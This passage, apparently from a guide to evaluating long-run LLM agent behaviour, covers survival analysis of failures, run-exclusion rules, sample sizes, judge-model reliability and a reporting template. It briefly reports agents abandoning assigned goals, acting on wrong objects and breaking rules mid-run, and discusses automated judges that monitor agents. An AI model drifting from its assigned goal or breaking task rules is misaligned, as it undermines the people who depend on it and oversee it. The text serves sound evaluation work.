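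In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs across eight models. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could claim a small reward and end the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. They counted claiming as failure and treated runs that waited to the end as censored.

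About 6.2% of runs failed at the first step and 17.6% failed overall, so the average hazard after the first step was only about 0.7%. The pattern differed between models. Some failed mostly at the start, while the hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small also rose towards the end. Pooling different models can give a misleading overall curve, as it can with METR's tasks, so each model needs a separate curve.

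Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a regression for the hazard $h$ at step $t$:

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \alpha_t + \beta x$$

Here $\alpha_t$ allows the risk to differ from step to step, and $x$ is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if not. Telling the agent to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of failure by 8.65, which would raise a hazard of 1% to about 8%. But this formula assumes the multiplier is the same at every step, so it can't show whether an effect grows. Adding a term $\gamma x t$ would test for this, since a positive $\gamma$ would mean that the intervention raises the odds by a larger factor later in the run.

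Restricted mean survival time is the average number of steps before failure, counting no run beyond a chosen horizon $u$:

$$\mu_u = \sum_{j=0}^{u-1} S(j)$$

Restricted mean survival time is useful when fewer than half the runs fail, because the survival curve then has no median. Bogdanov and colleagues report a value of 16.47 steps. This value fits a horizon of 19, because the steps are numbered from 0 to 19. With a horizon of 20, the 82.45% of runs that never failed would alone contribute 16.49 steps to the mean, which is more than the reported value. With a horizon of 19, the failed runs lasted 4.6 steps on average.

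That rules out the paper's median of about 17 steps among the runs that failed, because if half of them had lasted that long, their average would be at least 8.5. A restricted mean is easy to misread without the horizon and the share of censored runs, so the evaluator should always report all three.

### When to exclude a run

A fault in the harness can look like drift in the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a puzzle-game agent that checks each run for such faults. Ordinary code keeps the agent's record of goals and beliefs, and the model can only propose changes to it. A run is invalid if the code rejects more than 25% of the entries from any part of the agent, if a prompt exceeds its length limit, or if the model fails to repeat enough of the marker entries planted in each part of its prompt. Four of the first eight runs were invalid, and each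 led Arjmandi to a real defect.

Arjmandi scores two kinds of drift separately: abandoning the plan, and taking the planned action on the wrong object. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the abandonment score rose from 0 to 1.00, while the wrong-object score stayed at 0. A combined score would not have shown which kind of drift had increased. The increase is weaker evidence about the agent's goals than it seems, because the agent without a stored plan never saw the plan it was scored against. The abandonment score was also available for only two of the three runs. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, so the experiment can't link either score to success.

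Exclusion rules can hide the effect under test. Raj removed 12 of 288 sets of answers because each contained at least one answer that had not finished after 4,096 tokens. All the unfinished answers came from steered versions of Llama 3.1. In a test of long-run stability, an answer that never ends counts as a failure rather than as missing data.

The evaluator should exclude a run only for a fault that the model couldn't have caused, such as a server outage, and should apply this rule without knowing which model produced the run. Runs with malformed tool calls or endless loops should stay in the results. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyses its results both with and without runs that failed to meet a basic requirement, since selecting runs by their outcome can bias an estimate. Analysing the results both ways would also suit other exclusions.

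### How many runs

Suppose an intervention causes a serious failure with a chance of 1 in 10,000 at each step. The chance that it appears in a run of 1,000 steps is

$$1 - (1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

If a failure has a constant 0.01% chance of occurring at each step, 10,000 single-step tests would miss it with a probability of $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37%. Ten runs of 1,000 steps would miss it equally often, because they contain the same number of steps. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs about 30,000 steps, or 30 of these runs. Long runs are still useful because they reach contexts that single-step tests don't contain.

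If $n$ independent runs contain no failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is about $3/n$. Thirty clean runs therefore can't rule out a failure rate of almost 10% per run, and it takes about 300 clean runs to bring the limit below 1%.

Comparing two models takes more runs than detecting a single failure. The table gives the approximate number of runs per model for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

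| Reference failure rate | Changed failure rate | Runs for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference in whole-benchmark scores takes about nine complete passes per agent at the typical noise level, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

These figures assume independent runs, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation in task difficulty from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. If $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, then $m$ runs on each of $n$ tasks are worth about

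$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With 100 tasks, 10 runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, 1,000 runs are worth only about 180. Using the same tasks for both models helps, because much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. But if the danger exists only in rare tasks, running the same 100 tasks again can't reveal it.

Inserting errors reduces the number of steps needed to compare how well two models recover from mistakes. Suppose the reference model has a 10% chance of recovering at each step and the changed model has a 5% chance. After ten steps, 65% of the reference model's runs and 40% of the changed model's runs will have recovered, and about 60 inserted errors per model are enough to detect the difference. If mistakes occur naturally once per 1,000 steps, collecting 60 of them would take about 60,000 steps per model.

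### What existing measures miss

Each common measure covers part of the problem.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts given text | The model's response to its own mistakes |
| Single-turn safety score | Unsafe replies to separate prompts | Behaviour after a long history, and chances to do harm that arise later |
| pass@1 | The average chance of completing a task | When a run failed, and any rules it broke on the way |
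| All-runs-succeed rate | The chance that several runs of one task all succeed | Whether failures come early or late |
| Time horizon | The human task length at which an agent succeeds half the time | Changes in hazard during a run, and rare failures |
| Goal-drift score | Departure from an assigned goal | Harm unrelated to the goal, and often the cause of the departure |

Different measures can give conflicting results. Raj's settings stayed within 3 points on three multiple-choice tests when first selected, but they raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by an average of 6.6%. They also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 10.2 percentage points, although only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually. Multiple-choice tests require the model to generate little text from its own earlier output, which may be why these effects didn't show up in them.

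The share of tasks an agent completes in every run shows how consistent it is. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If every bug had been equally hard, it would have fixed 0.5% in all five. Much of its success therefore came from bugs it could fix reliably, and an intervention could first reduce its success on the others. None of these figures shows when in a run the agent went wrong.

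### Cost, unreliable judges and longer runs

The protocol is expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 per run. At that length, 430 runs of each of two models would take about 370 million tokens, excluding controls. The evaluator can save money by starting with the divergence tests and inserted errors, and by branching several short continuations from one long run. If those tests reveal serious harm, the long runs may be unnecessary, but a good result doesn't replace them.

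Automated judges raise false alarms in a larger share of runs as the runs get longer. A judge model that checks every step and wrongly reports a violation once in 1,000 steps would find at least one violation in 63% of clean 1,000-step runs. A noise floor from reference runs reveals these false alarms, but only if the judge makes them equally often for both models. For example, a judge that scores short messages lower could count the vector's intended effect as harm.

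Code should therefore check whatever it can, such as whether a forbidden file changed. But code can also be wrong. An error in Arjmandi's program credited 96 results in one run to the wrong object, which made the agent appear to drift. For everything else, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions from early and late in the runs, without knowing which model produced each run. Bogdanov and colleagues had two people check 200 of the judge's labels for the agents' stated reasons, and agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raj hid the model and steering condition from the judge but did not compare its scores with human ratings.

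No statistical method can guarantee behaviour beyond the tested length. Thirty clean runs of 1,000 steps suggest a risk below 1 in 10,000 per step, but applying that limit to 10,000-step runs assumes that nothing new happens after step 1,000. The agent might compact its history for the first time at step 1,200, or resume after an idle period like the one that triggered the Claude Code bug. The best protection is to test at the longest length expected in use and include such events. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can at least check whether results from 300 steps predict those from 1,000. A modest extrapolation is more credible if they do, and there is good reason not to attempt one if they don't.

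### Reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Type, strength, where and when it acts, and how the developer chose the settings |
| Comparison | Reference model, number of repeated reference runs, and controls of equal size |
| Setting | Tasks, harness, tools, sampling rule, compaction, and whether a step is a token, turn or tool call |
| Horizon | Longest length tested and longest length expected in use |
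| Sample | Number of tasks, runs per task, and exclusions for each model with reasons |
| Noise floor | Difference between the two sets of reference runs |
| Per-step divergence | Mean, 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles on both models' text, with the ratio $R$ |
| Growth | Difference from the reference model at each checkpoint, with 95% intervals, and each curve's error at the last checkpoint |
| Persistence | Effect remaining after the intervention stops, with the old cache and a rebuilt one |
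| Recovery | Type and number of inserted deviations, recovery rate for each model, and relapses |
| Two lengths | Success on the shared steps in the short and long versions, for each model |
| Survival | Curve for each model, early and late hazard, restricted mean with its horizon, and censored runs with reasons |
| Rare failures | Number observed and upper 95% limit per run |
| Scoring | What code checked, what a judge model scored, and agreement with people |
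| Conclusion | "On these tasks, for up to ___ steps, the difference from the reference model grew / levelled off / stayed constant / was too uncertain to classify." |
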